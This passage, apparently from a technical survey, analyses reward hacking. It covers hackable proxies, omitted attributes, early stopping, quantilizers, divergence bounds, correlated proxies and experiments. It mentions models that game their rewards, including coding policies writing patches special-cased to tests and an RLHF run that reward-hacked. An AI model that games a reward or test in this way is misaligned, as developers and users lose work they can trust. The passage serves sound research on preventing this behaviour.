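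Almost every realistic proxy is therefore hackable, but the theorem does not show how large the loss is or whether training would cause it. The definition also counts harmless cases. Skalse and colleagues note that a policy with a low proxy value and a very high intended value makes a pair hackable, although training would be unlikely to find that policy. They acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is stronger than the theorem supports.

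To limit the size of a reversal, one needs a limit on the error. If J(π, R̃) and J(π, R) differ by at most ε for every policy, no move can raise the proxy value by more than ε and also lower the intended value by more than ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this argument for policies trained in a simulator, where the reward is correct but the predicted consequences of actions are not. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ in total variation, which is the largest error in the probability of any event. Reversals larger than ε are then impossible if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

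[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the limit is 11 steps. Over a longer horizon, the errors can accumulate enough to produce a larger reversal, and the paper constructs an example.

### Finite sets of policies

If the robot can only clean each room or leave it, it has eight policies, and useful unhackable proxies exist. The original theorem for finite policy sets required only two policies with different occupancy measures, which is too weak a condition. If the set has exactly two policies, every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so any two such rewards give either the same ranking or opposite rankings.

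*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the corrected theorem. For any finite set of policies whose occupancy measures do not all lie on one line, and any reward R, there is a non-trivial R̃ that is unhackable with respect to R but not equivalent to it. Changing R gradually into its negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards, produces such an R̃. Every strict ranking between two policies reverses along this path, so it must pass through a tie, and the reward at the first tie is R̃. If the occupancy measures all lay on one line, all the policies would become tied at the same moment, which would make the reward trivial.

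For the coding policies, a proxy that assigns 0.45 to both π₀ and A and 0.60 to B would be unhackable, provided the environment allows such a reward, because it never ranks two of these policies in the opposite order to R. The theorem is of little practical help, since constructing such a proxy requires knowing R. The theorem also does not apply to a model that samples its responses from continuously adjustable probabilities.

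### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a common flaw in proxies, which is that they omit some of what people value. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, and the proxy depends on fewer than L of them. Improving any attribute uses shared resources. The intended value U(s) of a state s increases with every attribute, and so does its cost C(s). A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0 and no attribute is below its own lower bound.

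"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models an agent that has limited resources and optimises a proxy that counts only some of the attributes people value. The paper proves that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the agent could reduce it and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy counts.

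*Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper by Neth about the model, gives an example with two attributes. Let x measure how much of a program works and y how readable it is. The programmer's limited time requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can be negative. The intended value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone.

The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a value of 6.64. Optimising the proxy leads to y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, with a value of 4.25. An agent that starts at x = y = 3 therefore reduces the value from 6 to 4.25.

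The loss has no limit if readability can become arbitrarily bad. With a lower bound of −10 for y instead of 0, the agent gains less than 0.1 in x and ends with a value of about −5.7. With a lower bound of −100, the final value is about −95.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an exact condition for this behaviour. For every level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must form a compact (here, closed and bounded) set when the attributes' lower bounds are disregarded. If the condition holds, then for any u, however low, optimisation ends with a value of at most u whenever the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the example, neither attribute can exceed 4.32, so a total of at least u requires both to be at least u − 4.32, which keeps the set bounded.

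The condition tends to hold when an attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to improve, as it increases. One of the paper's examples is a recommender system with four valued attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being. Whichever two attributes the proxy included, optimising it eventually left users worse off than at the start.

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not imply a loss when attributes have the lower bounds they actually have. If the agent in the example starts at x = y = 2, optimisation raises the intended value from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any intended value that is bounded below. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)) leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the proxy still leads to the same poor state, but compactness fails. An acceptance rate cannot fall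 below zero, so the theorem about unlimited losses does not apply to it either.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest intended value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Full optimisation of the proxy then cannot reach the best state, so regret is positive.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Full optimisation then ends below the starting value.

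Minimal Balance holds in the example for any starting point. Actual Balance holds from x = y = 3 but not from x = y = 2.

These conditions are easier to believe than compactness, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The result depends mostly on the earlier theorem that omitted attributes fall to their minimum. That theorem requires every omitted attribute to compete with the proxy for resources, which is doubtful for some qualities of a trained model's output. Readable code may take no longer to write, and it may help a coding agent fix its own mistakes, in which case training on tests could improve readability. Error handling that the tests never exercise fits the requirement better, because it takes effort and earns no reward. The theorem also describes the end of optimisation, and Neth notes that it doesn't show how soon the decline begins.

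### Effort that the evaluation does not reward

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a related idea from economics, shown by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991, that people move effort towards tasks that are easier to measure. In the paper's model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers K. Dimension i has a true weight wᵢ and, if covered, a weight rᵢ in the evaluation. The agent behaves as if a covered dimension had weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an uncovered one had weight (1 − λ)wᵢ, where λ is the extent to which the evaluation, instead of the true objective, determines behaviour.

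With diminishing returns to effort, they prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an uncovered dimension and that the total value is below the best achievable. For example, suppose two dimensions each have a true weight of 1, quality is the square root of effort, and total effort is 1. The best split is even and gives a value of 1.41. If the evaluation covers only the first dimension, with r₁ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort there and achieves a value of 1.34, a loss of about 5%. If λ is nearly 1, the value is close to 1.00.

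This result depends on the assumption that the evaluation gives some dimensions of quality no weight at all. The paper presents it as proof that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, but having fewer dimensions is not sufficient. For example, a single score equal to the sum of the two qualities has one dimension instead of two, and maximising it gives the ideal split. The no-weight assumption describes a set of unit tests better than it describes human ratings or reward models, which usually reflect many qualities at once, though inaccurately.

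The theorem establishes positive regret, but it does not show that further training makes the result worse. If training were represented as an increase in λ, the value would fall steadily, but only because an agent with λ = 0 is already ideal by assumption in the model.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use. Because pairs of tools can interact, the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while developers probably extend the evaluation more slowly. If one pair in ten adds a dimension and the evaluation covers two dimensions per tool, it covers about 34% of the dimensions for 100 tools and 4% for 1,000.

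Their model does not support their conclusion that this decline in coverage makes hacking more severe without bound. With square-root returns, equal true weights, λ = 0.5 and rᵢ = 1, the loss is 5.7% of the best achievable value at 34% coverage and 1.7% at 4% coverage. The loss is smaller at 4% because an evaluation that covers almost nothing has little influence in the model, so the agent falls back on the true weights, which a real system may not have.

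They also propose a distortion index, the agent's weight for a dimension divided by its true weight, which developers could estimate before release. The index is useful for ranking dimensions when effort is equally productive in all of them. However, a covered dimension can get too much effort even when its index is below 1, contrary to the paper's claim that it would get too little. In the example with two dimensions, lowering r₁ to 0.8 gives the first dimension an index of 0.9, but it still gets 76% of the effort, when the ideal is 50%.

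### Why the intended value can rise first and then fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the path of optimisation geometrically. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy's value increases as its occupancy measure moves in that direction. Steepest ascent on the proxy reward R̃ moves in the direction of R̃ until it hits a face, then follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest.

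Suppose a model receives two equally common prompts and chooses between two responses to each. Let a and b be the probabilities that it gives the second response to the first and second prompts, respectively. Each policy is a point (a, b) in the unit square. Let the proxy value be 3a + b and the intended value 3a − b, so that raising a increases both values, while raising b increases the proxy value and reduces the intended value.

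| Point on the path | a | b | Proxy value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path reaches the side of the square | 1 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

At first, both values rise because the first prompt matters more. Once a reaches 1, the model can raise the proxy value only by increasing b, which lowers the intended value. The directions of the rewards have not changed, but the side of the square prevents further increases in a, which would raise both values.

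The angle between the two directions is 37° in this example. In general, Karwowski and colleagues first project both rewards onto the directions in which occupancy measures can move. The angle between the projected rewards is then a STARC distance. If it is below 90°, their values almost always rise together at the start of optimisation.

Researchers tested whether increasing optimisation of a proxy first raises and then lowers the intended value. Their experiments produced 30,400 data points in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They drew two random rewards, used one as the intended reward and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. For each proxy, they computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation. The intended value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

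The pattern is therefore common but not universal in these environments. The percentage depends on which environments and proxies were chosen, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models. Random rewards also lack the structure of real mistakes, such as a reward model's preference for long answers.

### When to stop

The geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers know that the projected angle between R̃ and R is at most θ. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy direction, it makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the intended direction. The step cannot lower the intended value as long as this sum is at most 90°. Training should therefore continue while φ ≤ 90° − θ and stop before the first step that exceeds this limit. The equivalent condition for moving from π to π′ is

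[J(π′, R̃) − J(π, R̃)] / (length of R̃ × distance between the occupancy measures) ≥ sin θ,

where the length is that of the projected reward. The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of movement, as a share of the highest possible rate. Under steepest ascent this rate never increases from one segment to the next, so a safe segment cannot follow an unsafe one.

In the square, the first segment follows the proxy direction, so φ = 0, and the second has φ = 72°. With θ = 37° the limit is 53°, which the second segment exceeds, so the rule stops the model at the side of the square, where the intended value peaks at 2.67. If the designers knew that θ was at most 18°, the limit would be 72° and training could continue safely to the end.

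Karwowski and colleagues prove that their method avoids the fall, and they derive regret bounds for it. A simple bound follows from splitting R into a part along the proxy direction and a part at right angles to it. If R and R̃ have the same length after projection, the regret at the stopping point is at most

proxy value still available + length of R × sin θ × D,

where D is the distance to the farthest possible occupancy measure. In the square this gives 0.67 + 3.16 × 0.6 × 1.20 ≈ 2.95. The actual regret is 0.33, because the best policy has a = 1, b = 0 and an intended value of 3.

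Stopping can also be a mistake. An intended value of 1.8a + 2.6b is at the same 37° angle from the proxy, but on the other side. It would rise from 2.67 at the stopping point to 4.4 at the end of training, so following the rule would miss a gain of 1.73. Designers who know only the angle cannot tell the two cases apart.

The limit on the angle is the critical assumption. Like other STARC distances, the angle cannot be calculated without R, so the designers need other evidence about how wrong the proxy can be. If θ is close to 90°, the rule permits almost no movement except directly along the proxy direction. The rule is also harder to apply to language models, because their updates follow gradients in the network's parameters, not steepest ascent in the polytope, and they have too many possible responses for anyone to list their occupancy measures. Developers could still use the rule to compare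 successive checkpoints if they could estimate the distance between them, but the true reward could fall between two checkpoints. The same paper derives a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain.

### How much information a proxy needs

Most of these results compare a policy with a somewhat better one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study when optimising a proxy leads to disaster. In their model, the policy and the environment determine the probability of each outcome. The intended reward R assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1. Such an objective is consequentialist, meaning that it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it. The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward R̃.

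The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or R. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does no further harm. The primordial value is the best expected result of fully optimising a reward chosen without that information. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might change the world beyond recognition. If the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value is well above it, a result is catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between them. The threshold must exceed the primordial value by at least half the standard deviation of the primordial result.

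To avoid catastrophe, the designers have to convey enough about the intended objective R through the proxy R̃. Marklund and colleagues measure this by the mutual information between R and R̃, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. If the designers send a fixed-length message of k bits and the agent builds R̃ from it, the mutual information is at most k. Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe proxy would require impractically many bits.

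A counting argument shows where such a requirement comes from. Suppose that optimising any particular uninformed reward gives an acceptable outcome with probability at most q. A message of k bits selects one of at most 2^k proxies. The probability that even one of them gives an acceptable outcome is at most 2^k × q, so an acceptable outcome with probability p requires

k ≥ log₂(p/q).

If q is one in a billion, a 50% chance of an acceptable outcome requires at least 29 bits. Those bits may not be enough, since they could describe the wrong part of R.

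Twenty-nine bits is very little compared with the answers to a million pairwise comparisons, which can carry up to a million bits about people's preferences. The counting argument rules out such a dataset only if q is below roughly 2^−1,000,000. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are under full optimisation of an arbitrary reward. They may be that rare if an outcome is the entire future of the world, but nobody has measured this. For a narrow task with few possible outcomes, the requirement could be small.

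The other important assumption is that the agent maximises R̃ exactly, with full knowledge of the environment. Marklund and colleagues emphasise that catastrophe in their model comes from competence, and they prove that limiting capabilities by the right amount avoids it and still produces valuable outcomes. They say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but training does not produce an exact maximiser of that objective. A language model begins as a base policy that has learned a great deal about acceptable behaviour from human text, and the information count for R̃ leaves this out. The RLHF penalty for moving away from the base policy is also not consequentialist, because it depends on the probabilities of the model's responses and not only on their consequences.

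## How far can the gap grow if the trained policy stays close to a trusted one?

A proxy may be badly wrong about outputs that the base policy π₀ almost never produces. If those outputs stay rare after training, they hardly affect the average error. Several bounds use this idea, and require only a limit on how far the trained policy π has moved from π₀ and information about the proxy's errors on π₀'s outputs, which designers can sample and check.

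Let c(y) = R̃(y) − R(y) be the proxy's error on output y, which is positive when the proxy overrates y. The proxy gap of π is E_π[c], the average of c over π's outputs. The bounds below limit E_π[c] using the distribution of c under π₀, and they differ in how they measure the distance between π and π₀.

### A cap on probability ratios

The simplest limit is that no output may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, where q lies between 0 and 1. If the proxy never underrates anything, c is a non-negative cost. Every term in its average then grows by a factor of at most 1/q, so

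E_π[c] ≤ E_π₀[c] / q.

With an expected cost of 0.001 under the base policy and q = 0.01, the expected cost after optimisation is at most 0.1.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a decision rule, the q-quantilizer, around this inequality. It ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero its choice approaches the highest-scoring output the base policy can produce. MIRI announced the idea in *New paper* (2015), motivating it with the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard to whether it causes a crash.

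Of all policies within the cap, the quantilizer has the highest proxy value, because it gives the best-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows. Every other policy that uses the full cap has at least as high a worst-case cost, since the whole cost could fall on the output whose probability rose most. A quantilizer therefore gives the best guarantee when designers know only the average cost k under the base policy.

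Suppose that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy and that k = 0.001. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed intended value is 1 − q/2 − 0.001/q. This is highest at q ≈ 0.045, where it equals 0.955. It falls to 0.895 at q = 0.01 and to about zero at q = 0.001.

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the proxy never underrates an output. Without it, small underestimates on common outputs can offset large overestimates on rare ones, so a low average error doesn't rule out large overestimates. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends Taylor's guarantee to proxies that underrate outputs by at most b. Since c + b is then non-negative and averages at most k + b, the limit on the expected error becomes (k + b)/q − b. With k = 0.001, q = 0.01 and b = 0.001, the limit roughly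 doubles, to 0.199. With b = 0.05 it is 5.05, which is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1.

Carey shows that if underrating has no limit, imitating the base policy is the only strategy with any guarantee. If the proxy can underrate without limit but overrate only by a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or full optimisation, never from a quantilizer in between.

The average cost under the trusted policy must also be small. For human demonstrations, *When to use quantilization* gives the usual justification, that people may forget to mention some failures in the reward but should not omit mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is plausible for careful demonstrators but weaker for a language model whose base policy already writes some special-cased patches.

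Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a robot had to hop forward but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward, so a reinforcement learning agent leaned over and fell. Quantilizers achieved a higher intended reward than full optimisation on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, video pinball and a car between hills. Pinball was the only task that satisfied the guarantee's assumption about underrating. It also had only 380 recorded games, so q = 0.01 leaves about four to learn from.

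### A budget on KL divergence

Developers who train language models usually control the KL divergence, which limits an average over outputs and not the ratio for each one. The largest expected error that any policy can have within a KL budget K is

sup E_π[c] = inf over t > 0 of (K + ln E_π₀[e^(tc)]) / t.

To see why no policy exceeds the right-hand side, define a tilted policy π_t whose probabilities are proportional to π₀(y)e^(tc(y)). The KL divergence of π from π_t cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

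KL(π‖π₀) − t E_π[c] + ln E_π₀[e^(tc)] ≥ 0.

Rearranging this gives a bound for each t, and the tightest bound is the infimum over t. The tilted policy whose divergence is exactly K attains it. If the errors have a maximum and K is large enough for a policy to put all its probability there, the infimum is that maximum. The bound holds for every policy whose divergence is at most K, so it applies to the trained policy even if training didn't find an optimum.

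A simpler bound follows if the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. Formally, ln E_π₀[e^(t(c − mean))] ≤ t²σ²/2 for every t > 0. The expected error can then exceed its base value by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

E_π[c] ≤ E_π₀[c] + σ√(2K).

For σ = 0.05, the average error can rise by at most 0.10 with a budget of K = 2 and by at most 0.20 with K = 8. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same argument to limit the gain in intended reward instead of the error. In its model, the base policy chooses responses without any information about their normally distributed rewards, and a policy within a KL budget K can gain at most σ√(2K) over it. The amount of preference data sets a separate limit.

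The general formula can be much tighter than the square-root bound. Suppose c is 1 for a patch special-cased to the tests and 0 for any other patch. The base policy writes special-cased patches 1% of the time, and the budget is 0.144, the divergence calculated in the first section. The general formula gives a maximum of 10% for the trained policy. The square-root bound also applies, because an error between 0 and 1 is always sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.5, but it gives a maximum of 28%.

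The general formula uses the average of e^(tc) under the base policy, and rare errors can dominate this average. If the base policy writes special-cased patches once in 10,000 attempts, the same budget allows the trained policy to write them up to 3% of the time. Someone who checks 1,000 base outputs has a 90% chance of seeing none, and would then calculate a limit of zero. With heavy-tailed errors, the average can be infinite for every positive t, so the formula gives no limit.

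### Other divergences

KL and chi-squared are both f-divergences, which have the form E_π₀[f(π/π₀)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. For a budget K on any of them, the largest expected error is

inf over t > 0 and m of m + (K + E_π₀[f*(t(c − m))]) / t,

where f*(s) is the largest value of us − f(u) over all u ≥ 0. The variables t and m are Lagrange multipliers: 1/t is the price of using more of the budget, and m makes the probabilities sum to 1. The two sides are equal because the constraint is convex and the base policy satisfies it with room to spare. For KL, f(u) = u ln u, and minimising over m returns the earlier formula.

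For chi-squared, f(u) = (u − 1)², and the formula implies a simple bound:

E_π[c] ≤ E_π₀[c] + (standard deviation of c under π₀) × √χ²(π‖π₀).

The bound is exact unless the worst-case policy would need negative probabilities. The table applies the three limits to special-cased patches. All three budgets allow the rate of such patches to rise from 1% to 10%, but they allow different increases when the starting rate is lower.

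| Limit on the trained policy | Maximum share if the base share is 1% | Maximum share if the base share is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio of at most 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| χ² of at most 0.818 | 10% | 0.9% |
| KL of at most 0.144 | 10% | 3% |

Distributionally robust training uses the same worst-case averages for a different purpose. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) minimises the largest expected loss over all distributions of preference data within some distance of the training data. This protects against future users whose preferences differ from the annotators'. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) does the same with chi-squared divergence as the distance, where duality reduces the search for the worst distribution to a problem with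 one variable. Both papers limit how far the data may shift, not how far the policy may move as in the bounds above.

### A proxy that correlates with the intended reward

Designers often choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary circumstances. For example, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the intended reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions the base policy visits. This definition does not depend on the units of the two rewards. The proxy may still be arbitrarily wrong about anything the base policy never does.

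Let σ_R and σ_R̃ be the standard deviations of the intended and proxy rewards under the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 says that for any policy π that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × ( [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ),

where χ² is the divergence of the occupancy measure of π from that of π₀. The left-hand side is the change in intended value. On the right is the gain in proxy value, minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

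The proof has three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Call them Z (intended) and Z̃ (proxy).
2. Write Z̃ = rZ + u. The first part is what the intended reward explains, and u is a residual. Under the base policy, u has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
3. Average both sides over the trained policy. The average of u can grow only because some probabilities have changed, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the standard deviation of u times √χ². Subtracting this from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the theorem.

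A less correlated proxy gives a weaker guarantee, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ² standard deviations. The guaranteed improvement is therefore at most √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is 0.63√χ² for r = 0.9 and 0.05√χ² for r = 0.1.

The guarantee is positive when the proxy gain divided by √χ² is greater than √(1 − r²). The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues in the previous section has the same form, with sin θ as the threshold. The two thresholds are equal if r is the cosine of the angle between the rewards, although the two results measure distance differently.

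### Best-of-N with normally distributed rewards

Best-of-N draws N outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which makes the divergences easy to calculate. If an output is better than a share v of the base policy's outputs by the proxy, and there are no ties, best-of-N makes it N × v^(N−1) times as likely. The ratio never exceeds N, so a non-negative cost can grow by at most a factor of N. Averaging over v gives

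KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N and χ² = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1).

Suppose the two rewards are jointly normal with correlation 0.9. The actual gain in intended reward is then 0.9 times the expected maximum of N standard normal scores. The table compares this gain with the bound from Theorem 5.1 and with a version that uses the KL bound in place of the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which is valid here because the residual u is normal. Gains are in standard deviations.

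| N | KL | χ² | Actual gain | Guaranteed by Theorem 5.1 | Guaranteed by the KL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 1.59 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31 | 2.11 | −0.10 | 1.38 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 511 | 2.92 | −7.3 | 1.94 |

At N = 16 the expected proxy gain is 1.77 and the penalty is √(0.19 × 7.26) = 1.17, so the guaranteed gain is (1.77 − 1.17)/0.9 ≈ 0.66. It peaks at 0.71 when N = 9. By N = 64 the guarantee no longer rules out a loss, although the actual gain keeps rising with N.

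Best-of-1,024 can do almost as much harm as Theorem 5.1 permits. With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of exactly 0.9, one can construct an intended reward for which it lowers the intended value by 6.8 standard deviations, close to the theorem's limit of 7.3. This reward rises almost in step with the proxy for 99.8% of the base policy's outputs but falls sharply for the 0.2% with the highest proxy scores, and best-of-1,024 mostly chooses from that 0.2%.

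The correlation alone does not distinguish this case from the normal one. Ruling it out takes further information about rare errors, which the KL version supplies by assuming that the residual is normal. A negative guarantee therefore means that a loss is possible under the stated assumptions, not that it is likely. If the rewards are normal, a developer who stops at N = 9 because the guarantee peaks there gives up more than half of the available gain.

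### Why similar actions are not enough

When a policy takes many steps, limits on individual actions can be misleading. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.5 separately at each of ten steps can make a whole sequence of actions 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as under the trusted policy. Its guarantee therefore holds only if q applies to whole sequences or policies.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar result for penalties on the average divergence between action distributions, discounted over time. For any f-divergence and any scaling of the penalty, there is an environment in which some policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalised proxy objective but has a lower intended value.

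The construction has two states that matter, A and B. The intended reward favours A, the proxy favours B, and an agent that leaves A never returns. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent leaves A with probability 1% per step under the base policy and 2% under the new one, B's share of the discounted time spent in the two states rises from 50% to 67%. But the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions in A is only 0.004 per step. With a discount factor of 0.999 and leaving probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the shift towards B is about the same and the divergence falls to 0.0004. Over a long enough horizon, any fixed penalty on the average divergence becomes too small to prevent the shift.

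The total KL divergence over a run is about 0.2 in both cases, because the agent under the new policy spends about 50 steps in A in the first case and 500 in the second. By the chain rule, the sum of the expected per-step divergences equals the KL divergence between the distributions of whole runs, so limiting the total does limit where the agent can go. The theorem applies to penalties on the average divergence.

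For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, divergence between responses equals divergence between occupancy measures, because the prompt does not depend on the policy. For KL, this remains true if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The equality fails for an agent whose tools return unpredictable results or that can reach the same state by different routes.

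### Experiments in five environments

The theorem suggests maximising J(π, R̃) − λ√χ² with λ = σ_R̃√(1 − r²). Laidlaw and colleagues tested this objective in five environments where optimising the proxy alone does harm:

- **Traffic.** Self-driving cars join a motorway among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the intended reward is a short average journey. Optimising speed makes a car block the slip road so that the motorway traffic flows freely.
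- **Pandemic.** A policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- **Glucose.** A policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The intended reward measures health risk, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- **RLHF.** A language model with 1.4 billion parameters learns from a small reward model, while a much larger one supplies the intended reward.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants in a grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered.

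The table shows the median intended reward over five training runs at the best penalty weight tested. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands, and higher values are better throughout.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
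| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended far below the base policy on the intended reward. With a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures, the traffic and glucose policies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the intended reward. In the glucose simulator, penalties on actions did not help, because giving slightly less insulin each time moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

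In the tomato environment, the chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures gave a higher median than training on the intended reward. The gains were small in the pandemic and RLHF environments. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on actions improved on the base policy by only 0.06, which is as large as the standard deviation between runs. (According to the paper's text, penalties on actions did not improve on the base policy there at all.) The occupancy penalty in the table recovered 11% of the possible improvement. The best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited, so chi-squared was not always the better choice.

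In RLHF, a language model judge preferred the chi-squared policy's responses to the base policy's in 52.8% of comparisons, against 51.5% for the KL policy's. The difference in reliability was more useful. The five chi-squared runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, while the KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one of them resulted in reward hacking.

These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the intended reward to choose the penalty weight. In traffic, the best weight for the occupancy penalty was 0.2σ_R̃, the value the theorem recommends for r = 0.98. With half that weight, the median was still −1.35, but results varied widely between runs, and with a quarter of it the median was −54.35. Five times the best weight gave −1.85, still better than the base policy. A developer who cannot measure the intended reward would therefore do better to err towards a large penalty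 in an environment like this one. The table reports rewards, not values of the lower bound, so it supports the training method more than the guarantee.

### Estimating r and the divergence

Using the guarantee requires a value for r, which designers can estimate from careful judgements of a sample of base outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues also derive it from a reward model's test error. If the mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of R, then r ≥ 1 − ε. A regression argument improves this to r ≥ √(1 − ε), because even the best linear prediction of R from R̃ has a mean squared error of (1 − r²) times that variance. With ε = 0.1, r is at least about 0.95.

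The guarantee is sensitive to the correlation r. In the best-of-16 example, it is 0.66 if r is 0.9, 0.19 if r is 0.8, and negative if r is 0.7. With 100 labelled outputs and an observed correlation of 0.9, a standard 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.85 to 0.93, but this assumes normally distributed rewards. For the constructed reward that collapses in the top 0.2%, a sample of 100 outputs would miss the collapse more than 80% of the time and show a correlation close to 1. Training directly against the worst reward consistent with r, as a 2026 extension does, still requires a value for r.

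An overall correlation can also be misleading when some prompts are easier than others. Suppose that differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance of both rewards and that the rewards agree perfectly on those differences, but their correlation among responses to the same prompt is only 0.5. The overall correlation is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but training can change only the responses. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards leaves every change in value the same, so designers can apply the theorem with r = 0.5. In this example, that makes the guarantee easier to obtain, because the proxy gain must reach 87% of the largest gain possible at a given χ², rather than the 97% required with the overall correlation.

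The χ² divergence is also hard to calculate for an agent. The probability of each response can be read directly from a language model, but an agent's occupancy measure has no such formula. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the trained policy's situations and actions from those of the base policy. If the discriminator is optimal, its output d is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's occupancy measure to the base policy's, and the average of e^d − 1 over the trained policy's behaviour equals χ². Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. In the glucose environment, where the researchers could check the discriminator's output against the correct log-ratio, the two were close.

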